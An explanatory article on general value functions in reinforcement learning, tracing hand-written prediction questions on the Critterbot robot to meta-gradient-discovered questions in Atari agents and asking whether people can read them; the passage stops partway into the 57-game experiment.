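# Meta-learned prediction questions in reinforcement learning, and whether people can read them

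## General value functions and meta-gradients

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. Most agents also learn to predict how much reward they will receive in the future, because these predictions help them tell good actions from bad ones.

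The same learning method works for signals other than reward. A robot can learn to predict the current in its motors, the light falling on a sensor or a collision with a wall. These predictions can speed up learning on the robot's main task or serve as extra inputs when it picks an action. In most systems, people have chosen which predictions the agent learns. Since 2019, several research groups have used an optimization procedure to choose them instead. It is uncertain whether this improves the agent's performance and whether a person can still tell what the predictions are about.

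### From reward to any signal

An ordinary value function gives the total reward an agent can expect to collect from each state onward if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, only rewards from the next step or so matter, and rewards far in the future count more as γ approaches 1.

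In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) pointed out that this definition depends on the reward function as much as on the policy, and that any other function could replace the reward. They called the result a general value function (GVF). The signal it adds up is now usually called the cumulant. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the everyday examples of whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible in the image.

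Sutton and colleagues also allowed a separate signal for the moment when the sum ends. Later definitions, such as the one in *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023), make do with a cumulant C, a discount γ and a target policy π, which is the way of behaving that the prediction assumes:

$$v^{C,\gamma,\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ \text{actions follow } \pi\,\right]$$

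The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over everything that might happen from state s. If C is the reward, the formula gives the ordinary value function.

Suppose that a robot has a bump sensor that will read 1 three steps from now and 0 at every other step. With the sensor as cumulant and a discount of 0.9, the sum inside the brackets, known as the return, is

$$0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81.$$

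The return would be 0.9 for a bump two steps away and about 0.39 for one ten steps away, so a higher number means a nearer bump. In English, the prediction question is "How soon will I hit something if I keep going?" "Hit something" corresponds to the cumulant, which is the bump sensor. "If I keep going" corresponds to the target policy, which drives forward at every step. "How soon" corresponds to the discount, which makes a near bump count for more than a distant one.

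The countdown is not always reliable. If the robot has a 90 percent chance of a bump two steps from now and will otherwise never touch anything, the correct prediction is again 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the robot stays pressed against the wall with the sensor stuck at 1, the sum grows to 8.1.

A discount that varies from state to state solves the second problem. Sutton and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the probability that the prediction stops on arrival in a state, so a discount of 0 at first contact ends the sum there even though the robot carries on. They illustrate how a prediction can end at a different time from the task with a race in which the racer's spouse cares less about the finish than about when the racer comes home for dinner. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) gives a formula for varying discounts in which the product of all the discounts along the way replaces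 the power of γ.

A varying discount also makes it possible to ask the robot's question so that the answer is a number of time steps. Sutton and colleagues set the cumulant to 1 on every step and the discount to 1 until a front proximity sensor passed a threshold, when the discount dropped to 0. For an obstacle three steps away, the answer is 3. Only the discount depends on the obstacle, so someone who looked at the cumulant alone could not tell that the question was about obstacles. The same problem can arise when people try to interpret a cumulant that no person wrote.

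### The question and the answer

The cumulant, discount and target policy together define the question, and the agent's learned estimate is its answer. The question has a correct value whether or not the agent finds it, and Sutton and colleagues call an estimate accurate to the extent that it matches that value. For them, the great attraction of GVFs as a form of knowledge was that the agent can check its predictions against later sensor readings, without human labels.

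Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, argue that if the cumulant, discount and policy are explainable, a person can see from them what a prediction is about. It is harder to see why the estimate has a particular value at a given moment when a neural network produces it. If a neural network also produces the cumulant, the paper's condition may not hold, and the question may be as hard to read as the estimate.

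Agents usually learn the answer by temporal-difference learning, which avoids waiting for the whole sum to unfold. After each step the agent computes an error,

$$\delta = C_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t),$$

and moves its old estimate v(S_t) by a fraction of that error. Take the robot again, with all estimates at 0, a prediction that stops at contact and, for simplicity, a full correction each time. The first run at the wall sets the estimate one step before contact to 1. The second run sets the estimate two steps before contact to 0.9, and the third gives 0.81 at three steps. The use of one estimate to correct another goes by the name of bootstrapping. The method carries over from reward to other cumulants almost unchanged: in the updates that *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, sets side by side, the new cumulant simply replaces the reward term.

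The robot can also learn about driving forward without driving forward all the time. *What Should I Know?* (Kearney, Koop and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual correction, which weights what the agent learns from each action by the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy the agent follows. If the target policy is to always drive forward, and the robot drives forward half the time and turns half the time, forward steps get a weight of 2 and turns get a weight of 0.

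### Two uses of a prediction

An agent can learn a GVF only for its effect on the rest of the network, in which case the prediction is an auxiliary task. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an influential agent of this type. Its policy and auxiliary tasks share an encoder, the part of the network that turns images into an internal representation, so the encoder keeps learning from errors on the auxiliary tasks even when reward is rare. One set of tasks was to change the pixels in each cell of a grid over the image as much as possible. Another task was to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero.

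On a set of three-dimensional maze games, UNREAL reached 87 percent of expert human performance, against 54 percent for the same basic agent without the additions, and it learned about ten times faster on average. The additions included extra training of the ordinary value function on replayed experience, so the auxiliary tasks do not account for the whole gain. The reward predictor only shaped the encoder, so Jaderberg and colleagues could oversample rewarded cases to make up half of its training data without biasing the policy or the value function.

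The alternative is to use the prediction as a predictive feature, meaning an input that the agent uses to choose actions. In Kearney and colleagues' design, the part of the agent that chooses actions receives the current observation and a list of GVF predictions. This can help when a prediction supplies information that the agent needs and the observation lacks.

An engineer can remove the auxiliary predictions after training without changing how the agent acts, because their contribution is already in the encoder's weights. This is also true of the discovery method in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019), which uses its questions and answers only during training. Removing a predictive feature, however, takes away one of the policy's inputs.

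This affects how much a person can learn by reading a question. Someone who can read the question behind a predictive feature knows one of the quantities the agent's actions can depend on. With an auxiliary task, the reader learns only about something that influenced the encoder during training, and the policy may rely on quite different aspects of the representation.

### The meta-gradient

An engineer who has to set a discount by hand usually tries several values and keeps the best. A meta-gradient adjusts such a setting while the agent learns. Write θ for the agent's ordinary parameters, the weights of its network, and η for the meta-parameters, which are settings that influence how θ changes. One learning step on a batch of experience τ is the inner update:

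$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta)$$

The agent then measures how well the new parameters θ′ do on a later batch τ′, by means of an outer loss L(τ′, θ′). The setting η need not appear in that loss. It did influence θ′, though, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}.$$

The first factor is how much the loss changes with a small change in the updated parameters, and the second is how much those parameters change with a small change in η. The procedure moves η a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and then repeats the cycle.

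For example, η could be the discount of an agent that stores one value estimate per state. Each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The agent moves from state A to state B without reward, and its estimate for B is 2. A discount higher by 0.01 would have raised the target for A by 0.02 and the new estimate for A by 0.002. The meta-gradient raises the discount if later experience puts the true value of A above the new estimate, and lowers it if the true value turns out to be below.

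Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) introduced the method in this form in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. They extended an idea that Richard Sutton had used in 1992 to tune learning rates. Their meta-parameters were the discount and a bootstrapping parameter, λ, which sets how much the agent's learning targets rely on its own later estimates (λ near 0) or on the rewards it actually received (λ near 1). They kept a fixed reference discount in the outer loss so that changing the learned discount would not also change the measure used to judge it.

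In a toy problem, Xu and colleagues let the discount differ between states in a chain. Every odd step gave a reward of 0.1, and every even step gave a random reward that averaged zero. The learned discount was high in the states with steady rewards and low in the noisy ones, where it cut off the sum of future rewards. A person can see at once why this is sensible, though it helps that the designers built the chain to have this solution.

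The larger test covered 57 Atari video games, with scores scaled so that 100 percent is human level. In games that began from positions in human play, the unmodified agent had a median score of 144.4 percent with a discount of 0.99. Tuning the discount by meta-gradient, with 0.99 as the reference, raised this to 233.2 percent. Fixing the discount at 0.995 by hand gave part of that gain, with a median of 211.9 percent. The meta-gradient still improved on this stronger baseline, reaching 267.9 percent with the discount tuned and 292.9 percent with λ tuned as well. Tuning λ alone helped much less, and it slightly lowered the score when games began with a random number of idle moves.

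Xu and colleagues also met a problem that affects any agent whose prediction questions change during training. When the discount changes, the learned estimates are still based on the old one. To fix this, they gave the policy and value function the current meta-parameters as an extra input. Without this input, the median score fell from 267.9 to 183 percent, well below that of the agent with a fixed discount.

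A change in η affects every subsequent update, but for their Atari agent they calculated only its effect on the next one. The number of updates included in this calculation is called the unroll length, which was 1 here. Longer unrolls capture delayed effects but require more memory and computation.

Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* that the method applies to any differentiable component of an update rule, not only the discount. They list intrinsic rewards and auxiliary tasks among the things researchers had already tuned with it. The discount is one part of a GVF's question. If η also determines the cumulant, the same chain rule adjusts what the agent predicts.

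### An unlimited supply of questions

A cumulant can be any function of what the agent senses, and a target policy can be any way of behaving, so there is no limit to the questions an agent could try to answer. It has time and memory for only some of them. Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021) observe in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* that the designer usually chooses the questions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists auxiliary predictions that include the next reward, the end of the episode and the value function over several horizons.

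Designers have little theory to guide them. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes mixed results for some of the most promising tasks, with large gains in some cases and marginal gains in others. Designers can't rely on accuracy either, because an agent can perfectly predict a signal that is always 0 and gain nothing from it. Kearney and colleagues warn more generally that a low prediction error does not make a prediction useful for choosing actions.

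Kearney and Pilarski wrote in 2019 that how to choose predictions without a designer was "largely unknown", and *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) named the discovery of useful GVFs as an important area of research. Meta-gradients make it possible to choose questions by their effect on how well the agent later does its task, which accuracy does not measure. A designer who writes a question knows what it is about, but a discovered question, set by optimization, is a collection of learned weights from which a person has to work out what the agent is predicting.

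## Questions written by people for robots and prostheses

Some of the first large collections of GVFs ran on the Critterbot, a small robot that researchers at the University of Alberta built for experiments on learning. It has a comma-shaped frame, a tail for pushing objects and three wheels that let it move in any direction. Its sensors detect light, heat, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles, acceleration and the state of its motors. Sutton and colleagues note that some of these readings would be hard to model by hand. For instance, servers in the next room can disturb the magnetic sensor, and people leaning over the robot cast shadows on its light sensors. The researchers instead wrote prediction questions about the sensors and let the robot learn the answers.

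### What the robot learned

Horde, built by Sutton and colleagues, gives each question its own small learner, called a demon. All the demons learn at the same time from whatever the robot is doing. One demon learned the time-to-obstacle question described earlier while the robot drove forward, reversed and rested in turn. Another used the same construction to learn how many time steps the robot would take to stop. Its target policy was to stop, and a wheel's speed replaced the proximity sensor. The experimenters started the robot on carpet, suspended it in the air, then placed it on a wooden floor. The prediction became accurate on carpet and adapted after each change.

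A demon can also learn how to reach a goal. Its target policy is then to take the action its current estimates rate highest. Sutton and colleagues had eight demons each learn to maximize a different sensor reading while the robot spun in place at random. After 100,000 steps, a little under three hours, all eight had learned nearly optimal behavior. A single demon needed about 25,000 steps when it controlled the robot itself, so training the eight one after another would have taken about twice as long. In a separate test, a demon learned from eight and a half hours of random wandering how to turn toward a bright light and drive straight to it.

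Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands of demons at once on laptops, but the results they report come from one or eight at a time. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) describes related work from 2011 in which a robot learned thousands of predictions accurately in real time, but all of them were for the same policy.

White's doctoral thesis, *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (2015), describes such an experiment more fully. For three hours and twenty minutes, the Critterbot followed the walls of a pen two meters across and passed a bright lamp on nearly every lap. Ten times a second, it predicted 53 sensor signals over four horizons ranging from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. The cumulants also included 487 of the binary features that the robot computed from its sensors, for a total of (53 + 487) × 4 = 2,160 predictions. A laptop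 updated all of them in 55 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond time step.

Many of the sensor predictions were good. The eight-second prediction for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell as it passed. By the end of the run, the median sensor prediction explained 80 percent of the variance in the correct values, having already reached 71 percent after half an hour. The robot never learned to predict some signals, such as its acceleration along one axis over two seconds. Its predictions of the binary features were much worse, explaining only 30 percent of the variance even without the 170 features that never changed.

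The magnetic sensor was supposed to give White's robot a rough sense of direction, but he found, unexpectedly, that its readings changed sharply in one corner of the pen. He guessed that there was a power cable in the floor. The robot learned the pattern anyway, and its eight-second prediction of the sensor explained 91 percent of the variance. Anyone could have said that this prediction was about the magnetic reading over the next few seconds, but to understand why it rose and fell, they would also have needed to know what was under the floor.

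White could write more elaborate questions by letting the discount vary. One set was about what each of the four light sensors would read when the robot rounded its next corner. The prediction errors were between 6 and 11 percent of the variance.

Predictions about behavior that the robot was not currently following were harder to learn. White combined 49 sensors, three short horizons and five target policies, each of which repeated a single action such as turning left. This gives 735 predictions, although his results refer to 749. The median prediction explained 40 percent of the variance after 6.7 hours. White thinks this figure was lower mainly because the robot only briefly followed any one target policy before switching to something else. Checking the predictions' accuracy took up about half of the run, because White had to interrupt learning for each test. To test predictions about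 turning left, for example, he made the robot turn left for 50 steps.

### Three meanings of readable

White drew the 487 binary features at random from about 6,000, so people did not write all these questions one by one. Nearly all of these features indicate that one sensor, or a pair of sensors, is within a certain range, so a person with the list of ranges could still work out what each prediction was about.

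This is less clear for the largest experiment in the thesis, in which the robot learned 2,500 predictions about 300 target policies. Each of White's policies gives every action a probability that depends on a random selection of the robot's features, with random weights. The questions are precise, but it is hard to see how anyone could describe in words what the robot does when it follows such a policy.

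A prediction can be understandable in at least three ways: its question refers only to the agent's own sensors and actions, the agent can check the answer against its own experience, or a person can grasp what the prediction is about. "How soon will I hit something if I keep going?" is understandable in all three ways. A question about a sensor under one of White's random policies also refers only to sensors and actions, and the robot could check the answer by following the policy, but a person would struggle to say what the question means.

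Most people would find a prediction of the robot's position on a map easier to understand than a prediction of infrared readings, but White ruled it out because the position is not in the data the robot receives. He explains that he imposed such restrictions so that the robot's knowledge could always be checked against its data stream.

The main reason these researchers gave for using predictions was that a robot can check them itself. White contrasts predictions with a database of facts, which people or logical inference have to keep correct. As the database grows, people make more mistakes and the logical checks take too much computation. A robot that predicts its own sensor readings can find its errors by waiting to see what happens, so White expected this kind of knowledge to grow with the available data and computing power.

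Sutton and colleagues make a similar argument about the languages researchers had tried for representing knowledge. Formal logic is expressive, but its statements are hard for a machine to learn from raw sensor data. A machine can learn differential equations from such data, but they cannot directly express a simple fact such as "If I keep moving, I will bump into something within a few seconds." GVFs were an attempt to make knowledge both expressive and learnable, with later sensor readings as the standard of truth. Neither this argument nor White's depends on whether people can read the predictions.

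White used a second robot, a relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, to show how a machine can use such a check without human help. One of its demons predicted the battery current while the robot turned on the spot. The experimenters put a load on top of the robot. When it next tried to turn, the prediction was wrong, and a measure of unexpected error rose sharply. White had programmed the robot to keep following a demon's target policy while that measure was high, so it kept spinning until the prediction improved and then returned to its usual behavior.

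In these experiments, people still decided which predictions the robot would learn, even when they chose them using random numbers. White suggested in his closing chapter that future systems might generate demons exhaustively or adapt the set as they learned. He was thinking mainly of scale, and he did not discuss there how this would affect people's ability to understand the predictions.

### From touch to rooms

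In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, largely finished by 2013, Ring (2021) tries to connect predictions about the next few seconds of sensor data to ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that there is a room next door. He proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own senses and actions. On this view, "My keys are in my pocket" means roughly "If I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys."

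Ring criticized the tradition of writing knowledge as symbols. His example was Cyc, a very large database of facts. Visitors to its website were once asked to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. People can answer without having weighed either, because they can imagine picking them up. Ring thought Cyc lacked this experience of the world and could not have gained it from more facts about pillows.

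His main argument is a thought experiment with twelve layers of predictions. The lowest layer consists of pixels, touch and force sensors, and a few actions. The higher layers correspond roughly to doorways, walls, rooms and floor plans. Each layer works the same way, because the answer to one GVF can serve as the cumulant of another.

In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) use a simplified version of the first few steps. The agent, which has a sensor that detects contact with a wall, first learns to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. It then learns to predict what this touch prediction would be if it turned left. Suppose the agent is standing with a wall on its left. Whenever it turns left, its touch prediction rises to 0.9, so it gradually learns to expect 0.9 from a left turn. It can then estimate that there is a wall on its left, even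 while it faces away from the wall and touches nothing. A similar prediction for right turns covers the other side, and later predictions can build on both.

The agent can check its touch prediction directly against the contact sensor, but it checks the left-turn prediction against the touch prediction, which is itself an estimate. If the touch prediction is wrong, the left-turn prediction can match it perfectly and still be wrong about the wall.

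Ring also left symbolic interpretation out of his list of what a learning agent needs from its knowledge, explaining in a footnote that it was not an immediate goal. He adds that people can interpret the knowledge in his example, which is not surprising, since he designed the layers himself to represent rooms. The example makes a good case that GVFs can represent a room, but it doesn't show that an agent choosing its own predictions would come up with a similar representation.

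### What people can see in a prediction

In 2022, eleven years after Horde, Kearney, Günther and Pilarski wrote in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* that nobody had explored whether systems of GVFs are explainable. Their case depends on the cumulant, discount and policy being explainable themselves, the condition described earlier. They concede that these three parts are not an explanation in ordinary language. Someone still has to turn "front light sensor, discount of 0.9875, follow the wall" into "How bright will it be over the next eight seconds or so?", which is easy enough for a light sensor. White's random policies suggest that the condition can fail even when researchers have specified every part of the question.

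The paper is more cautious about answers. If an estimate is a weighted sum of raw sensor readings, the weights show how much each reading contributed. But most systems first convert the readings into other features, and the paper acknowledges that the weights then lose this simple interpretation, both in neural networks and in simpler methods. White's robot, for example, used no neural network in the wall-following experiment, but each of its predictions was still a sum of 457 weights, nearly all of which belonged to ranges of sensor values. A person could list the weights behind any prediction, but the list would be a poor explanation.

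Much of the paper is about an agent explaining its decisions to itself, which is an unusual sense of "explanation". The paper argues that an agent should track how variable its estimates are, how much it is still learning and whether an error is unexpected, to decide which predictions to rely on. One of its examples is the measure that kept White's robot spinning under its load. These signals help the agent check its knowledge, and they could do so even if no person understood the question.

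The evidence about people comes from studies in which a person and a learning machine shared control of a task. In a 2016 study by Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski, a learning system took over some of the switching between the functions of a prosthetic arm that responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles. According to Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, such systems performed better than ones that people controlled directly without any learning, but participants did not trust a machine that acted on predictions they could not see. When the researchers displayed the raw predictions, participants could understand them and use them to make good decisions.

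The paper also cites a 2019 study by Parker and colleagues in which the user controlled a robotic third arm. The robot predicted the torque in its motors, as a stand-in for hitting something in the workspace. The researchers turned this prediction into a vibration on the user's own arm, which helped the user position the robotic arm precisely. In a virtual-reality study from the same year, Pilarski and colleagues used sounds to convey a machine's predictions of how valuable objects were, and people did better at a foraging task. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski do not report the size of these effects.

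In these studies, people benefited from seeing, feeling or hearing the machine's current answers, which is different from reading the definition of a question. The authors point out that the signals need not be in human terms and that people get to know a machine by working with it. A user might well learn what a vibration means from what tends to follow it, without hearing the word "cumulant." But users already knew what an impact and a valuable object were, and both mattered for their task, so the results are only weak evidence that people could make sense of a cumulant with no familiar counterpart.

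### Accurate but useless

People can understand a question without knowing whether its answer will help the robot. Kearney and colleagues argue that judging predictions by their accuracy can pick the wrong one. In their thought experiment, a signal jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0. The discount is 0.3, so a good prediction rises just before the signal does. They compare an estimator that rises in advance with one that repeats the signal's previous value. The second has the lower total error, but if the signal were a collision, its warning would come too late.

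Suppose, for example, that the signal stays at 1 for 100 steps, and that the return is multiplied by 0.7 so that a steady signal of 1 has a return of 1. An estimator with perfect timing that reads 0.3 too low throughout the pulse has a total squared error of 100 × 0.3² = 9. The estimator that repeats the past has a total of about 4.2, because it is badly wrong for only a few steps at the beginning and end of the pulse. It does better by this measure even though all its mistakes come when a prediction is most needed.

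Kearney and colleagues then tried the touch predictions in a square pen in the video game *Minecraft*. They trained two systems on the same three questions, about touching something ahead, after a left turn and after a right turn. In one system, the learner predicting touch ahead received features computed from 100 random pixels of the agent's view. In the other, it received a single input that never changed, so it had to give the same answer wherever the agent was. This second learner would predict touch after a step in contact with a wall, and would gradually stop after steps without contact.

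The researchers scored the predictions with RUPEE, a measure White had introduced in his thesis to avoid long test runs on the robot. RUPEE roughly estimates how far a learner is from the best prediction its inputs allow. The learner with the constant input scored better. The left-turn and right-turn predictions that relied on it were badly wrong about the walls, but even their RUPEE scores barely showed this, since their error built up over 250,000 steps at about the same rate as in the system with visual input.

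This experiment shows slightly less than the thought experiment. The learner that could see also predicted actual touch better, so it was more accurate in the ordinary sense. The problem was RUPEE, which makes allowance for poor inputs and can therefore favor a learner that has almost nothing to learn from. The same problem applies to White's 2,500 predictions, because he tracked their progress with RUPEE and did not test them directly. His experiment is good evidence that a robot can update that many predictions in real time, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate.

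Kearney and colleagues could recognize the bad touch prediction because they knew what it was for. It was supposed to indicate whether a wall was within reach before the agent touched it, and a prediction that repeats the touch sensor adds nothing to the sensor. A program that had only the RUPEE scores would have kept the wrong prediction. The readable question helped the designers because they could compare what the prediction did with what they had meant it to do. But readability did not guarantee a good result, since both systems had exactly the same questions. The researchers recommend examining the learning process to see how relevant a prediction's input features are to what it predicts. This check might have exposed a touch prediction whose only input never changed.

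## Questions discovered by Atari-playing agents

Kearney and colleagues wrote the touch questions for *Minecraft* themselves. In the agents that Veeriah and colleagues built in 2019, a neural network produced the cumulants, and a meta-gradient trained that network to make the agent better at its main task. The researchers hoped an agent would gain "unanticipated useful knowledge" by answering questions it had found itself.

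Earlier programs had built networks of predictions without a designer, but Veeriah and colleagues note that this work did not use meta-gradients and covered only relatively simple problems. They tested their method on two small navigation problems and on Atari games.

### The two networks

The first network, with weights θ, plays the game. It computes the policy, the ordinary value function and the answers to the GVF questions from its encoder's representation of the last few observations. Each output is only a weighted sum of the encoder's features (for the policy, the sums are then converted to probabilities), so most of the processing of the screen has to happen in the encoder.

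The second network is the question network, with weights η. It takes the next few observations and outputs a number for each cumulant. On Atari it also outputs a discount for each cumulant, but in the navigation problems the researchers set the discount by hand. The target policy is always the policy the agent is currently following, and the method does not choose it. In English, each question ends with "if I keep playing the way I play now." The correct answer therefore changes as the agent's play improves, even if η stays the same.

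The question network can legitimately use future observations because any question about the future needs a signal that arrives later. The robot with the bump sensor also had to wait a step to find out whether it had hit something. Here the agent waits a few steps, computes the cumulants from what it has seen in the meantime, and uses them to correct its earlier predictions. The answers still depend only on past observations. Veeriah and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because the agent never needs the questions or answers to pick an action.

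### Learning the questions

The algorithm has an inner loop, which trains the agent, and an outer loop, which trains the question network. In the inner loop, the agent plays for a short while with its current weights and then updates them to reduce two losses:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \alpha' \nabla_\theta L^{RL}(\theta_{k-1}) - \alpha' \nabla_\theta L^{ans}(\theta_{k-1})$$

The first loss, $L^{RL}$, is the usual loss for the main task. It trains the value function to predict reward and the policy to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The second loss, $L^{ans}$, measures how far the answers are from the discounted sums of the cumulants. The step size α′ sets how far each update moves the weights. The agent makes L updates, using its latest weights to play each time, while η stays fixed.

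The outer loop then changes η once:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \alpha \nabla_\eta \sum_{k=1}^{L} L^{RL}(\theta_k)$$

Only the main-task loss appears in this formula, so the outer loop does not reward accurate answers or questions that a person would recognize. The weights η affect the sum only through θ, which changed in the inner loop because the cumulants and discounts served as learning targets. The program computes this effect by applying the chain rule backward through all L updates. The agent then continues from its latest weights, and the cycle repeats.

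Adding up the losses after every update favors questions that help early. If two sets of questions lead to the same task loss after ten updates, but one has already lowered it after three, the sum is lower for the faster set, while the loss after the tenth update is the same for both. Veeriah and colleagues tried both versions on three Atari games and found that both could work, but the summed loss was more stable.

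This calculation requires storing a copy of the agent's weights for each of the L updates. Veeriah and colleagues say the backward calculation takes about as much computing time as the forward one. A reviewer of the paper thought this was slightly misleading, because the forward calculation for a single change to η already includes several rounds of training.

### One update at a time

In an appendix, Veeriah and colleagues work out what happens if the program looks only one update ahead and ignores everything later. The update for the question network becomes

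$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L^{RL}}{\partial \theta^{enc}}\, \frac{\partial u_\eta}{\partial \eta}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta^{enc}}$$

where u is the cumulant, y is the agent's answer and θ^enc are the encoder's weights. The derivation treats the cumulant itself as the target for the answer, as if the discount were 0.

The first factor describes how the task loss changes when the encoder's weights change. The last factor gives the direction in which the encoder's weights move when the agent learns to give a higher answer. If moving in that direction lowers the task loss, the product of these two factors is negative, so the minus sign in front makes the update raise the cumulant; if it raises the task loss, the update lowers the cumulant. The middle factor converts this change in the cumulant into changes in the question network's weights.

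The update raises a cumulant wherever learning to predict it would improve the encoder for the main task. The formula does not depend on whether the cumulant corresponds to anything a person could name, such as an object or event.

A toy example, invented here as an illustration, reduces the agent to a single weight θ. Its answer is simply y = θ, and the cumulant is a single adjustable number η. One inner step moves the answer halfway to the cumulant:

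$$\theta' = \theta + 0.5(\eta - \theta)$$

The main task's loss is ½(θ′ − 2)², which is lowest when the weight θ′ is 2. Both η and θ start at 0, and for simplicity θ returns to 0 before each inner step. The meta step size is 1.

In the first round, θ′ is 0. The slope of the task loss with respect to θ′ is 0 − 2 = −2, so raising θ′ would lower the loss. A change in η changes θ′ by half as much, so the meta-gradient is −2 × 0.5 = −1, and η rises from 0 to 1. In the second round, θ′ is 0.5, the meta-gradient is −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, and η rises to 1.75.

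The agent is now learning to predict a signal of 1.75, and the signal is still rising. The weight that suits the task is 2, but nothing in the agent's world has that value. η would also rise past 2 toward 4, because each inner step covers only half the distance from 0 to η, and half of 4 is 2. If the inner step covered only a quarter of the distance, η would end up at 8. It would therefore be a mistake to look for something in the world that matches the cumulant, because its value depends on the agent's step size as well as on the task.

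In the real algorithm, θ keeps its value from one round to the next. If θ does the same in the toy example, η overshoots to about 2.4, and then both settle at 2.

The toy example leaves out that the real agent must compute its cumulants from its observations, using the same weights η in every situation. If a cumulant had no regular connection to what the agent had seen before, the agent could learn to predict only its average. The discovered questions therefore had to depend on some regularity in the game, but people might have no name for it.

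### Learning from the answers alone

Veeriah and colleagues first tested whether the discovered questions could train an encoder by themselves. The main-task loss trained the policy and the value function, but the encoder learned only from practice at answering the questions.

One of the navigation problems, Collect-Objects, is a grid with four rooms and two objects. The agent starts in a random place and has 40 steps. It gets a reward of 1 for picking up the first object and 2 for picking up the second one afterward. In the other problem, Puddleworld, the agent moves around a square in steps of about 0.05 of the square's width, with some random noise.

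The researchers compared the discovered questions with three alternatives. One agent predicted the next reward. A second learned pixel control, UNREAL's task of changing the image in each cell of a grid. A third had the same question network as the main agent, but the network kept its random initial weights. This comparison is the most informative because the two agents differ only in whether the questions improve with training.

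In both navigation problems, the agent with discovered questions learned an optimal policy, while the agents with random questions and reward prediction learned notably worse ones. In the three Atari games in the paper's main text, the agent with discovered questions performed about as well as IMPALA, a strong standard agent whose encoder learned directly from the main task for 200 million frames. The agents with reward prediction, pixel control and random questions learned almost nothing. Results were similar across the full set of six games, and on two of them, *Gravitar* and *Frostbite*, the agent with discovered questions did significantly better than IMPALA.

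These results show that a meta-gradient can find questions good enough to train an encoder on video game images. They are weaker evidence that these questions are better than the ones people write. The outer loop adjusted the discovered questions using the main-task loss, so information about the task could reach the encoder through them. Pixel control and random questions did not give their encoders this information. Reward prediction did depend on the task, but it gave the encoder only one number to predict, instead of the 128 that the discovered questions gave it. Whether random questions fail also depends on how they are generated, since *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) later reported good results with a different design.

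The standard agents reached their final scores within 3 million steps in the navigation problems and 200 million frames on Atari. The agents that relied on questions alone needed more experience, so their better scores on *Gravitar* and *Frostbite* probably came after more training than IMPALA had.

### How many questions, and how far ahead

The researchers used 128 questions and an unroll length of 10, except when testing the effect of these two settings. Each reported score is an average over three runs, which is few for methods whose results can vary a good deal between runs.

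The researchers varied both settings in the two navigation problems and got similar results in each problem. In Collect-Objects, two questions were too few to train a good encoder. With every larger number they tried, the agent eventually learned an optimal policy, but it took longer with 128 questions. They did not tune either setting for the other experiments, so the main results do not come from searching for values that happened to work well.

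The unroll length mattered more. With an unroll length of 1 or 2, the encoder was too poor for the final policy to do anything meaningful. Longer unrolls generally gave better results, but an unroll length of 50 did worse than 25.

Xu and colleagues had successfully tuned a discount by looking only one update ahead, but this failed for cumulants. The reason may be that cumulants affect the policy less directly. The discount changes the targets from which the agent learns its value function, while a cumulant first changes the encoder, and in this experiment the policy benefits only once its own weights have adjusted to the new features. If, for instance, the encoder begins to register the second object in Collect-Objects, the agent still has to learn to walk toward it. The appendix is consistent with this explanation, since the one-step formula leaves out any effect of the questions on the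 policy's and value function's own weights, but Veeriah and colleagues did not test it.

Veeriah and colleagues suspected that the longest unroll did worse because the meta-gradient became noisier. Later work makes this plausible. *One Step at a Time* (2021) measured meta-gradients in a small problem with rewards but no choice of actions, using the average 40-step meta-gradient as a reference and computing 2,048 meta-gradients for each estimate. With longer unrolls, the average came closer to the reference, but individual estimates were more spread out. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) reports the same pattern. Because an agent learns from these noisy estimates, the extra noise beyond some unroll length may do more harm than the more accurate average does good. However, neither paper's result comes from the agent that Veeriah and colleagues used.

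### Fifty-seven games

In practice, there is little reason to stop the encoder from learning from the main task, so Veeriah and colleagues ran a second experiment on 57 Atari games in which both the main task and the questions trained the encoder. They compared this agent with IMPALA alone and with IMPALA plus either reward prediction or pixel control. All agents trained for 200 million frames. They chose the settings for the auxiliary tasks on ten of the games and used the same settings for all 57.

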